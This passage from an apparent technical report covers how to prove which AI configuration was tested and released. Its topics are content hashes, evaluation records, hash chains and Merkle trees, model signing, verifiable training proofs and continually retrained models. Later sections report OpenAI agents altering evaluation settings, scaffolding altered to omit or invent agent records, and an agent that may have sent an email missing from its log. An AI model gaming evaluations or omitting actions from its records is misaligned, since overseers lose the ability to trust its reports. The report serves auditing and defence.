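- **Artefact continuity:** the exact package that the team evaluated is the one it deployed. The team checks this by comparing content hashes, because a build number is only a name.
- **Behavioural continuity:** the full configuration that the team evaluated is the one now running. The same code with a different model version would meet the artefact condition and fail this one.
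- **Evidence continuity:** the test results came from this configuration and not from a predecessor. Reusing Monday's report after Wednesday's edit would break this condition.
- **Authority continuity:** a person entitled to approve the release approved this system, for this use, in the right order relative to the evidence. If a manager signed at nine and the test finished at noon, the approval can't have rested on the result.

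Software can check all four if the records exist, and can block a release when something is missing. It can't check whether the manager read the report or whether the pass mark was sensible.

The bank's test environment differs from the live one on purpose, because the test agent should use invented customers and a separate database. A check that required every field to match would block every release, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Azarang therefore divides the fields into two groups. Source code, dependencies, instructions, tool interfaces, software library versions, the choice of model and the safeguard policy must match, and a mismatch blocks the release. The environment's label and settings meant to vary between environments may differ, and the software only reports these differences. For the bank, *H* should cover only the fields that must match.

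It would be sensible to freeze this division in a baseline before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer could move the safeguard policy into the group that may differ between testing and deployment, test with strict filters, deploy with loose ones, and still pass every check.

Azarang also grades release processes on a scale of depth:

| Depth | What a release has to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
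| 1 | Approval by an entitled person, with no evidence required |
| 2 | An automated test, with no link to the artefact's exact identity |
| 3 | An automated test whose result is tied to a content hash |
| 4 | The same, plus an approval that refers to that hash |

The depth numbers only rank processes, and the ranking is weak at the bottom because depths 1 and 2 guard against different failures. A process with both an approval and an unlinked test counts as depth 2. The bank would be at depth 2 if its test reports and approvals named only "version 3". It could reach depth 4 by putting *H* in both.

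### What 47 platforms record

Developers are more likely to keep a record if their tools produce it automatically, so Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms in August 2026. Twenty of them, including GitHub Actions and Jenkins, build and release ordinary software. The other 27, including Amazon Bedrock, Hugging Face and the platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic, serve AI models or run agents. The survey covered four kinds of record on each platform, and each of the 188 resulting cells was graded default, optional (the user must turn on a separate feature) or absent. Anthropic's Claude did the grading twice, the second time without seeing the first grades, and Azarang settled the disagreements.

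| Kept by default | Software delivery (of 20) | Agents and model serving (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash of the artefact | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a deployment, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance | 0 | 11 |
| Content hash of the whole configuration | 0 | 0 |

No platform's default record included a content hash of the whole configuration. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, comes close with a hash that covers the weights, prompt template, system instructions and parameters, but not the serving settings.

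Agent and model-serving platforms increasingly offer numbered versions. By default, 16 of the 27 save most or all of the configuration as a version that nobody can edit. This is an improvement, since an auditor can at least ask for version 3 and read it. But the saved version may contain addresses, as on Vertex AI, or depend on something outside it. On Vercel, a team can change its routing rules so that a different model answers, without changing the deployment's identity.

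Approval records are much more common on the software delivery platforms. Google Cloud Build, for example, saves the approver's account, the time, the decision and any comment. Of the 27 agent and model-serving platforms, 14 have no approval record, usually because they have no approval step separate from deployment itself. Several record who requested a deployment but not who approved it. A company could therefore have a better record of who approved a change to its website than of who approved an agent that issues refunds.

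Azarang graded platforms on their vendors' documentation, which can be wrong. If vendors overstate what their platforms record, fewer than 16 platforms actually have fixed versions, and the finding of zero is more likely to be correct. An undocumented feature could still contradict that finding, though operators could hardly rely on it.

The grading is a weaker point. The two passes gave the same grade in only 78 of 108 cells for the agent and model-serving platforms. They matched more often on hashes of the whole configuration, for 43 of 47 platforms, and no platform produced such a hash by default according to both passes. But two sessions with the same AI model can make the same mistake, and Claude was also grading its own maker's platform. One person resolved every dispute. Azarang kept hashes of the pages consulted so that others can repeat the survey, and plans to rerun it by February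 2027. The results may date quickly. OpenAI, for instance, had scheduled a 30 November 2026 closure for the services that stored versions of customers' prompts and agents.

### What 30 software projects published

A suitable platform doesn't help if the team doesn't publish the evidence. Azarang also studied 30 public projects on GitHub, which computes content hashes for uploaded files by default. Half had adopted tools for making attestations, which are signed statements about how an artefact was made or tested. The other half were popular projects with active releases. The study compared the depth each project declared in its release instructions with the depth outsiders could confirm from what it published.

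All 15 adopters declared depth 3, as expected, because Azarang had selected them for using these tools. Five achieved it, meaning that anyone could take a file from the release page and find an attestation that matched its hash. Two published files with hashes, but the study found no attestation for them, so they reached only depth 2. Seven published nothing on the release page that anyone could check, only the copies of the source code that GitHub generates automatically. The evidence did not settle the last project's depth.

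The seven projects may have done everything they promised, but they publish their finished programs in separate public registries, where the study did not look. An auditor would find the promise on one website and any evidence on another, with no link between them. The study confirmed that five of the 15 adopters kept their promise, or five of the seven adopters it could measure, and quoting only one of these figures would mislead.

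The result about the seven depends partly on a late rule change. The graders first treated most of these releases as falling short. After Azarang had reconciled the two sets of grades, an external check led to the discovery that the releases contained no uploaded files, and a new rule changed nine grades across the study to "undetermined". The new rule is more sensible, because a missing file isn't a failed check, but it calls for more caution because it was written after the results were seen. The two grading passes agreed on the confirmed depth of only 19 of the 30 projects, although both identified the same five successes.

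The study covered ordinary software releases from one website, so it doesn't show how often AI developers deploy the configuration they tested. It does show that outsiders can measure whether a project's published evidence matches its promises.

### What an evaluation record has to contain

A hash can identify the tested system without telling anyone how to interpret the score. To reuse a result, an auditor also needs to know how the developer produced it:

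| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| System | Hash of the configuration, and the model that gave each answer |
| Test | Exact version of the tasks and scoring code |
| Prompts and scaffolding | Full text, code revision, tools and memory handling |
| Sampling | Reasoning effort, randomness, length limits and any seeds |
| Grader | Person or model, instructions, scoring guide and pass marks |
| Runs | Number of attempts, exclusions and how the developer combined the scores |

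An answer in an evaluation doesn't always come from the model being tested. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a task in Claude Code, the product could pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that this switch was recorded in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had replied. Evaluators using the API got a refusal instead, and could count it as a failure or retry with Opus 4.8. Two honest evaluators could therefore publish different scores for "Fable 5".

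Graders also change, so a score could rise because the judge has become more lenient. Snowflake's *Version targeting for Cortex Agent and Cortex Analyst evaluations* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to let users fix the versions of both the agent and the metric used to evaluate it. The metric version sets the judge model, its prompt, the scoring guide and the thresholds.

Even careful developers make mistakes with evaluation settings. In June 2026, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level reported for the model's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". In September, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical evaluations, because it had run the evaluations with the wrong configuration. Readers can allow for mistakes like these if the record includes the settings and keeps the original result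 next to the correction.

The number of runs determines how small a change an evaluation can detect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and after an edit to its instructions the true rate is 77%. If each version attempts *n* independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/*n* + 0.77 × 0.23/*n*)

For the three-point drop to be twice the standard error, each version has to be tested on about 1,500 tasks. With 100 tasks each, the standard error is almost six points, so the agent could easily appear to improve even if it got worse. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. If a record contains only the two percentages, a reader can't tell whether the test had a realistic chance of detecting the decline.

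Evaluation records also need a way to expire. *R-BED* (2026) proposes tying each piece of evidence to a fixed configuration, with a review date, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. When something changes, the team withdraws only the results that depended on it. This would save a lot of retesting, but it relies on the list being right. For example, Anthropic's instruction to write short answers looked like a matter of style, so a team could reasonably have left it off the list for the coding tests it affected.

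### What system cards disclose

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and reports its evaluations at release. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders could connect such documents to the models being served. Seven of the nine model providers in their sample published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had evaluated, and no provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the document described. One rater did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The scoring relied on public material, so the study can't show what providers record internally.

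The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 reported results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers could request a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to connect that snapshot with the results. They gave Anthropic only partial credit because, for some dangerous capabilities, the Claude Opus 4.7 card reported the highest score across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate the worst a model could do, but that score may not come from the model that Anthropic released.

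More recent cards are fairly open about these choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified, and identifies which of the two models each section tested. The models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a checkpoint hash could not distinguish them. The card describes those safeguards less exactly, giving Mythos 5.1 "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another, so an auditor would need the actual settings.

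OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran its main tests of harmful requests without the product's system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour, but tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the safeguards on. Both choices are reasonable, provided nobody quotes a result from one configuration as evidence about the other. The card also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that graders and datasets change over time. Differences between figures in cards from different years may therefore reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

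Better identification is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who saves the hash can retrieve the same version later. Developers of closed models could publish a hash of the tested configuration without revealing its contents, although outsiders would still need a way to check that the live service matches it.

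### When ordinary software records are enough

Many AI products may need only a content hash of their software to identify their configuration. The hash is enough if a team fixes the model, keeps the prompts with the code, retrieves nothing at runtime and uses tools that don't change. Azarang accepts this and predicts no advantage from anything more elaborate in such cases.

A hospital that sorts incoming letters with a downloaded model could meet these conditions. It would store the model file, instructions, settings and serving software in one package and hash it. If the test report and the approval both included that hash, the hospital would reach depth 4 with tools that software teams have used for years. It should also record the hardware and drivers, and rerun some tests after replacing them.

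The argument fails if the hospital adds a search over current patient guidelines, because the guidelines can change while the package stays the same. The hospital would then need to save a dated snapshot of the guidelines with each evaluation, or allow them to change and test how well the system works with new ones.

A model's name, even a dated one, isn't enough to identify the exact system when another company hosts the model. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026 and collected 69,600 "fingerprints", codes that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind a response. Requests to the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of responses. Customers therefore can't use the codes to confirm that a model's behaviour stayed the same, though a new code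 doesn't prove that it changed, since the code could reflect different hardware or serving software.

A team that uses a hosted model can still hash its own instructions, tools, documents and settings, and record the provider's dated name for the model with the hashes. The record should mark that name as nominal, so that an auditor can see which parts of the release claim the team can prove and which part relies on what the provider says.

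## Proving that the records are true

A content hash in a test report identifies the tested system, but the developer usually computes the hash, writes the report and stores both. An auditor who won't take the developer's word needs to establish whether anyone has altered the record, whether it was complete when written, and whether it describes what happened.

Suppose a developer runs a safety test on a model three times. The model fails twice and then passes. Staff could hide the failures in several ways:

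| What staff do | Property that fails | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Log all three results, then delete the failures | Integrity | A hash-linked log whose latest hash somebody else holds |
| Log only the pass | Completeness | A second record of test runs, kept by somebody else |
| Log a failure as a pass | Truth | Running the test again, a second record or a cryptographic proof |

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. An international auditing standard separates occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the record includes every event (Zhao, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026). Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails, but these logs secure only integrity, meaning that later changes to the record can be detected.

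### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain links each log entry to everything before it. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is an entry and ‖ stands for joining two pieces of data end to end, the hash stored with the entry is

*h*<sub>i</sub> = hash(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>i</sub>)

If staff delete a failed test, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But whoever runs the log can recompute the later hashes to produce a chain with no visible break. Somebody outside the developer's control therefore has to hold a recent hash. An auditor who received the latest hash on Monday can tell on Friday whether anyone has rewritten the entries up to Monday. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log run inside the operator's systems still requires trust in the operator, and proposes anchoring the hashes in a blockchain.

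Chains are inconvenient for checking a single entry, because the auditor has to work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The rule for each parent is

*h*<sub>parent</sub> = hash(*h*<sub>left</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>right</sub>)

For a log with four entries, A to D, the steps are:

1. Hash each entry to get *h*<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>B</sub>, *h*<sub>C</sub> and *h*<sub>D</sub>.
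2. Join and hash the pairs to get *h*<sub>AB</sub> and *h*<sub>CD</sub>.
3. Join and hash those two to get the root, a single hash that depends on every entry.

Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to know whether C is in the log. The developer hands over C, *h*<sub>D</sub> and *h*<sub>AB</sub>. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with *h*<sub>D</sub> to get *h*<sub>CD</sub>, and combines that with *h*<sub>AB</sub>. If the final hash equals the root, C is in the log. The two hashes from the developer are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with *n* entries needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes. For a million entries that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash takes 32 bytes. The auditor also learns nothing about the other entries, which helps when most of the log is confidential.

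A developer can use the same tree for a consistency proof, which shows that Friday's log begins with Monday's and that nobody has removed or reordered Monday's entries. These methods are well established. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events. It also describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs that protects billions of certificates, which browsers use to identify websites.

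A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show a different one to each auditor. One defence is to have independent witnesses sign each new root, so that everyone can check they have the same root. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses this defence in a system for recording what AI agents do. The system also gets a timestamp from an outside authority, which proves that a record existed by a certain time. Such timestamps would also stop a developer from backdating a pass mark chosen after seeing the score.

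Tamper-evident logs can conflict with rules on deleting old data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests keeping the hashes and inclusion proofs of deleted records so that an auditor can still check the rest of the log. The auditor can then tell that a deleted record existed, but not what it contained.

### Signed models and build records

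A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An AI model usually consists of many files, so the OpenSSF Model Signing format covers them all with one signature, which the developer applies to a manifest of the files' hashes (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). A user who downloads the model can then detect whether anyone has replaced the weights or a configuration file.

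NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A signature can also cover datasets, but when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025, fields for the sources of the training data and the hardware were only planned. An auditor can therefore use the signature on a checkpoint to confirm who published it, but not how they made it.

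Developers can use in-toto, a format for attestations that identify each artefact by its content hash. In April 2025, in-toto reached the highest maturity level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects (CNCF, 2025).

SLSA grades how far users can rely on such statements. According to SLSA's *Build*, a developer reaches build level 1 by recording how a package was built, which mainly catches mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. At level 3, the platform is also hardened to protect against tampering during the build.

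SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added levels for source code. The highest level requires two trusted people to review every change, as Smith describes in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA* (2025). AI developers could sensibly apply the same rule to changes in rewards and data mixes. When version 1.2 was released, the project was still developing separate tracks for build environments and dependencies.

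An attacker who takes over the signing machine can get a valid signature for anything. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, and published a version that stole users' credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that signatures from a compromised pipeline are still valid because they come from the legitimate pipeline.

### Why auditors can't check a model by rebuilding it

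Auditors of ordinary software don't have to trust the signer if the build is reproducible. They can repeat the build and compare hashes, and a mismatch is a sign of tampering.

This usually fails for a trained model because of the way computers round numbers. Double precision, a common format, keeps about 16 significant digits, so the order of operations can change the answer:

(10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> = 0

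(10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 = 1

Just above 10<sup>16</sup>, the format can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 10<sup>16</sup> + 1 down to 10<sup>16</sup>. Training adds up contributions from many examples on many chips, and the chips may not finish in the same order each time. Two runs with the same data and settings can therefore get slightly different sums. Developers usually train AI models in less precise formats, so the rounding errors are larger.

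Each training step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so an error carries forward. Suppose two runs differ by one part in 10<sup>16</sup> and the difference grows by 0.1% per step. After about 37,000 steps, the difference is as large as the weights. Real differences don't grow this steadily, and in reinforcement learning they can jump. A tiny change in a probability can lead the model to choose another word, which changes the answer, the reward and the update.

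An auditor who retrains a model and gets a different hash can't tell whether anyone tampered with the original, because honest training runs can also produce different hashes. Signatures also miss tampering that happens before signing. If an attacker adds poisoned data on the developer's training cluster, the developer's signature on the resulting checkpoint will still be valid. Google (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee from model signing assumes trustworthy training infrastructure. Users can detect changes made to the file after signing, but they still have to trust the signer and the signer's machines.

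### Repeating part of the work

Splitting the pipeline, as Cesarano and Monperrus suggest, can reduce this reliance on the signer. Preprocessing, file conversion and compression can give identical results every time, so auditors can repeat these steps and compare hashes. In the earlier example of a faulty dataset, an auditor with access to model M could compress it again and confirm that the result is Q, the model customers use. This would take far less computation than training either model. The auditor would then need other evidence only for the training.

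Researchers have also made training repeatable across different chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer compute with extra precision, round the results and record which way it rounded the close cases. An auditor with different chips could then round those cases the same way. The researchers reproduced training exactly for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

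Repeating a whole training run is expensive, though. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, it would cost roughly another $2.75 million in computing. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that audits by re-execution either expose confidential weights and data or need as much computing power as the original training.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reduce the computation needed to check a training record. The trainer saves checkpoints, and the auditor repeats only a few of the stretches of training between them. The repeated stretches never match the originals exactly, so the auditor has to accept small differences. In 2022 and 2023, other researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could exploit this tolerance to forge a training history with less computation than real training requires.

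Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their method relies partly on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the examples the developer says it was just trained on, the record is probably false. The method caught the attacks then known against proof-of-learning, but it might miss a small amount of undeclared data.

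A later idea is to work out how much honest runs vary and check whether a repeated run falls within that range. Cesarano and Monperrus call this promising but not yet available at the scale of frontier training. A wide range would also make cheating easier, which was the weakness of proof-of-learning.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't easily inspect or alter. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If that software also hashes its inputs and outputs, an auditor can confirm, without repeating the training, that a particular program turned a particular dataset into a particular checkpoint.

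The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. This is still an improvement if the main worry is that the developer might rewrite its own records. But Cesarano and Monperrus found in 2026 that hardware attestation, too, did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs, so its overhead there is unknown. A large run may use thousands of chips, and each chip's attestation covers only the work done on that chip.

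### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. For a proof of training, it also commits to the data. The proof then shows that applying a stated procedure to the committed data produces the committed weights. These systems do exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result.

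Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that it gave a particular answer, because training takes a long time and each step depends on the one before (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Early systems handled only small models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that one of them, VeriML, took 16.7 seconds to prove a computation that ran in 1.5 seconds on a small image model. In 2024, a system called Kaizen proved full training steps for an image model with 10.1 million parameters, taking almost 15 minutes per step.

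*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving only a form of fine-tuning that changes a small adapter. This leaves far fewer updates to prove. The proof covers the model's answer, the calculation of how the adapter should change, and the update itself.

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT also works on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it proves a test result instead of the training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and an acceptable range. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the score.

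| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Time to make it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s |
| Liao and colleagues (2025) | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step on one example | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | Under 4 s |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | 13 billion | A test on 512 tokens | 131 s at 13 billion, plus about half an hour to commit to the weights once | Under 0.5 s |

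Proving time adds up over a training run. At the slowest rate that Liao and colleagues report, the proofs and commitments for fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about 93 days on a single graphics chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster results for a similar method, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, or between two and four days for 10,000 steps. The final proof is 4.1 MB, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second. This makes proving practical for a modest fine-tuning run on a valuable product. Nobody has come close to proving the pretraining of a model like the 129-billion-parameter one that Marin trained in 2026.

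The figures for zkLLMPoT are also less reliable than the others, because Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on artificial inputs and added up the results. But the method could fill a gap in evaluation records by letting the developer of a closed model prove that a score came from the committed weights without revealing them. The proof uses a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so the auditor would need separate evidence linking that copy to the model users get. The proof would also contain no information about which data or rewards produced the model.

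Even a perfect proof of training can show that a committed dataset went into a model, but not that the developer obtained the data legally or labelled them correctly. It also would not reveal that the developer trained ten models and submitted a proof only for the one that looked best. A complete log of all training runs would show that.

### Records that AI agents write about their own work

In July 2026, OpenAI agents altered evaluation settings, which is a good reason to keep records where the systems they describe cannot alter them. Those systems often write the records themselves. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents. In every one, only the scaffolding that ran the agent wrote the record, and none kept anything that an outsider could check without trusting the scaffolding.

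They then altered a coding tool called aider so that it wrote false records and protected them with its own hash chain. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, rejects a reply if the model asks for several actions at once, and then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5. Each of these records looked orderly and contained nothing false, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

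Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made a small change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. One model detected 49% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and flagged 10% of the originals.

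A second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger, outside the scaffolding, of the messages between the scaffolding and the model, and compared it with the scaffolding's own record. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the scaffolding's record, and anything only in that record had been invented. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. The researchers made the alterations themselves, so someone determined to cheat might evade detection more often, but they would also need access to the ledger.

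Zhao proves that a second writer is necessary. Suppose an agent's log contains only approved actions. The agent may have done nothing else, or it may also have taken an unapproved action and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only this log can establish that every action had approval. Hashing and signing the log don't help, because the omitted action was never in it. An auditor can still disprove the claim by showing that a single unapproved action happened and that no approval for it exists.

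Zhao illustrates this with an invented company whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the company's agent sends it. The agent's signed log lists three such emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account, so one is missing from the log. Zhao leaves open whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email, because both could use the account and the gateway can't show which of them did. For another email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the separate server that issues approvals had no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, the agent broke the policy.

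AI developers could apply the same principle to training. If agents launch the runs and write up the results, the cluster's scheduling software can independently log every job, and the storage system can log every dataset that a job reads. An auditor could then compare these logs with the agents' reports to look for failed tests or datasets that the agents left out. When the same company controls all the systems, this protects against false records from its agents and individual teams, but not from the company as a whole. If a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider can act as a more independent second writer, although it may see only how much computing each job used.

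The second record needs to be complete too, which can conflict with keeping the system running. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another logging system for agents, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its storage fills up so that logging never delays the agent. In tests it recorded every expected call to models and tools, but overall it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence the test scenarios required. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, so agents shouldn't have access to it.

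Dropping events is reasonable for routine activity, as long as the log shows the gap. For actions such as changing a reward, editing a test or releasing a model, the developer should block the action until the outside log confirms that it has the entry.

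## Models that are retrained continually

Even a complete log kept by an outsider is hard to use if the model it describes changes several times a day. A digital thread assumes that artefacts stay fixed and that one version is authoritative at any moment. Retraining a model continually after release undermines both assumptions in several ways, which need different fixes.

### From named releases to updates every few minutes

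When Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, most developers of language models trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new named model every few months. Their company, Cursor, which makes a code editor, released new versions of its Tab model much more often. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

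Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version "as often as every five hours". In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

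By 2022, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was continuing to train a recommendation model on live user actions after release. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes the system, which has two kinds of parameters. Sparse parameters are separate lists of numbers for individual users, videos or adverts. Dense parameters belong to the shared network that combines those lists into a prediction. The system copies changed sparse parameters to the live servers every few minutes and dense parameters once a day, when traffic is lowest.

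Researchers are working on similar systems for language models. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that updates an agent's weights while the agent is in use, behind an ordinary chat interface. A customer's software could therefore keep sending requests to the same address while the model learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of keeping a model current and finds that online reinforcement learning adapts best when facts change, but is sensitive to noisy rewards. Users' reactions are a noisy reward, because people sometimes reject good answers and accept bad ones.

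### One name for many checkpoints

DeepSeek used the model name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases. A test report that gives only this name could describe any of the ten. Abraham and Bucknall use this example in their study of "silent updates", which are undisclosed changes that materially affect a live system's behaviour. DeepSeek published release notes, so users could at least find out that the model had changed.

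Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on what they disclose about versions and changes. Scores ranged from 8 out of 37 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with an average of 44%. All nine used dated or numbered names, but only five documented a version that users could pin, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. Eight had a public changelog, but these mostly covered new models and prices. Three or four providers (the paper gives both figures) described changes in the behaviour of existing models, and two flagged changes relevant to safety.

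The best-known comparison of two versions under one product name is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first edition of the paper, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, and many people concluded that GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics.

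Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the test gave no evidence of lost ability.

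Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version, which called almost every number composite. The March version did better in this test than in Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because it could recognise easy composites but not hard ones. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even.

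Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions only because OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots, although Cesarano and Monperrus cite this case as one in which users had no earlier version to return to. However, OpenAI kept such snapshots for just a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Several versions at once

Even on a single day, different users may get different versions of a model. None of the seven providers that Abraham and Bucknall could assess on this point disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using. Someone who tests a model through the developers' interface therefore can't be sure that the public chatbot runs the same version. Companies also test releases by giving different versions to different users, as Cursor did with Composer 1.5.

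Versions also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon planned to keep it on Bedrock for another 143 days. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters that OpenAI's own interface doesn't, so customers of the two services can get different answers from the same GPT-5 model. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI stated how precisely it stored each model's weights.

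A single live model in Monolith contains parameters of different ages. At three in the afternoon, it might combine dense parameters from midnight with a user's sparse parameters from a few minutes earlier. Liu, Zou and colleagues noticed no conspicuous loss of quality from this mixture, but it may never have existed as a saved checkpoint. Monolith saves a snapshot of its training servers once a day, and those servers hold newer dense parameters than the live ones do. An auditor who hashed the snapshot would therefore get an exact identifier for a model that users may never have encountered.

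### Users as a source of training data

In a simple lineage graph, data lead to a model and the model leads to a product. When developers train on data from live use, the product also leads to new data. Version 12 of a model, for example, descends from version 11 and from what users did in response to it. If version 11 was faulty, replacing it doesn't remove its influence, because later versions are trained on users' reactions to its mistakes.

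Tab's reward illustrates how a model shapes its own training data. In the simplified form that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, the model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Users therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions in total while being interrupted less often. But users can't accept or reject suggestions that Tab holds back, so those suggestions provide no feedback for further training.

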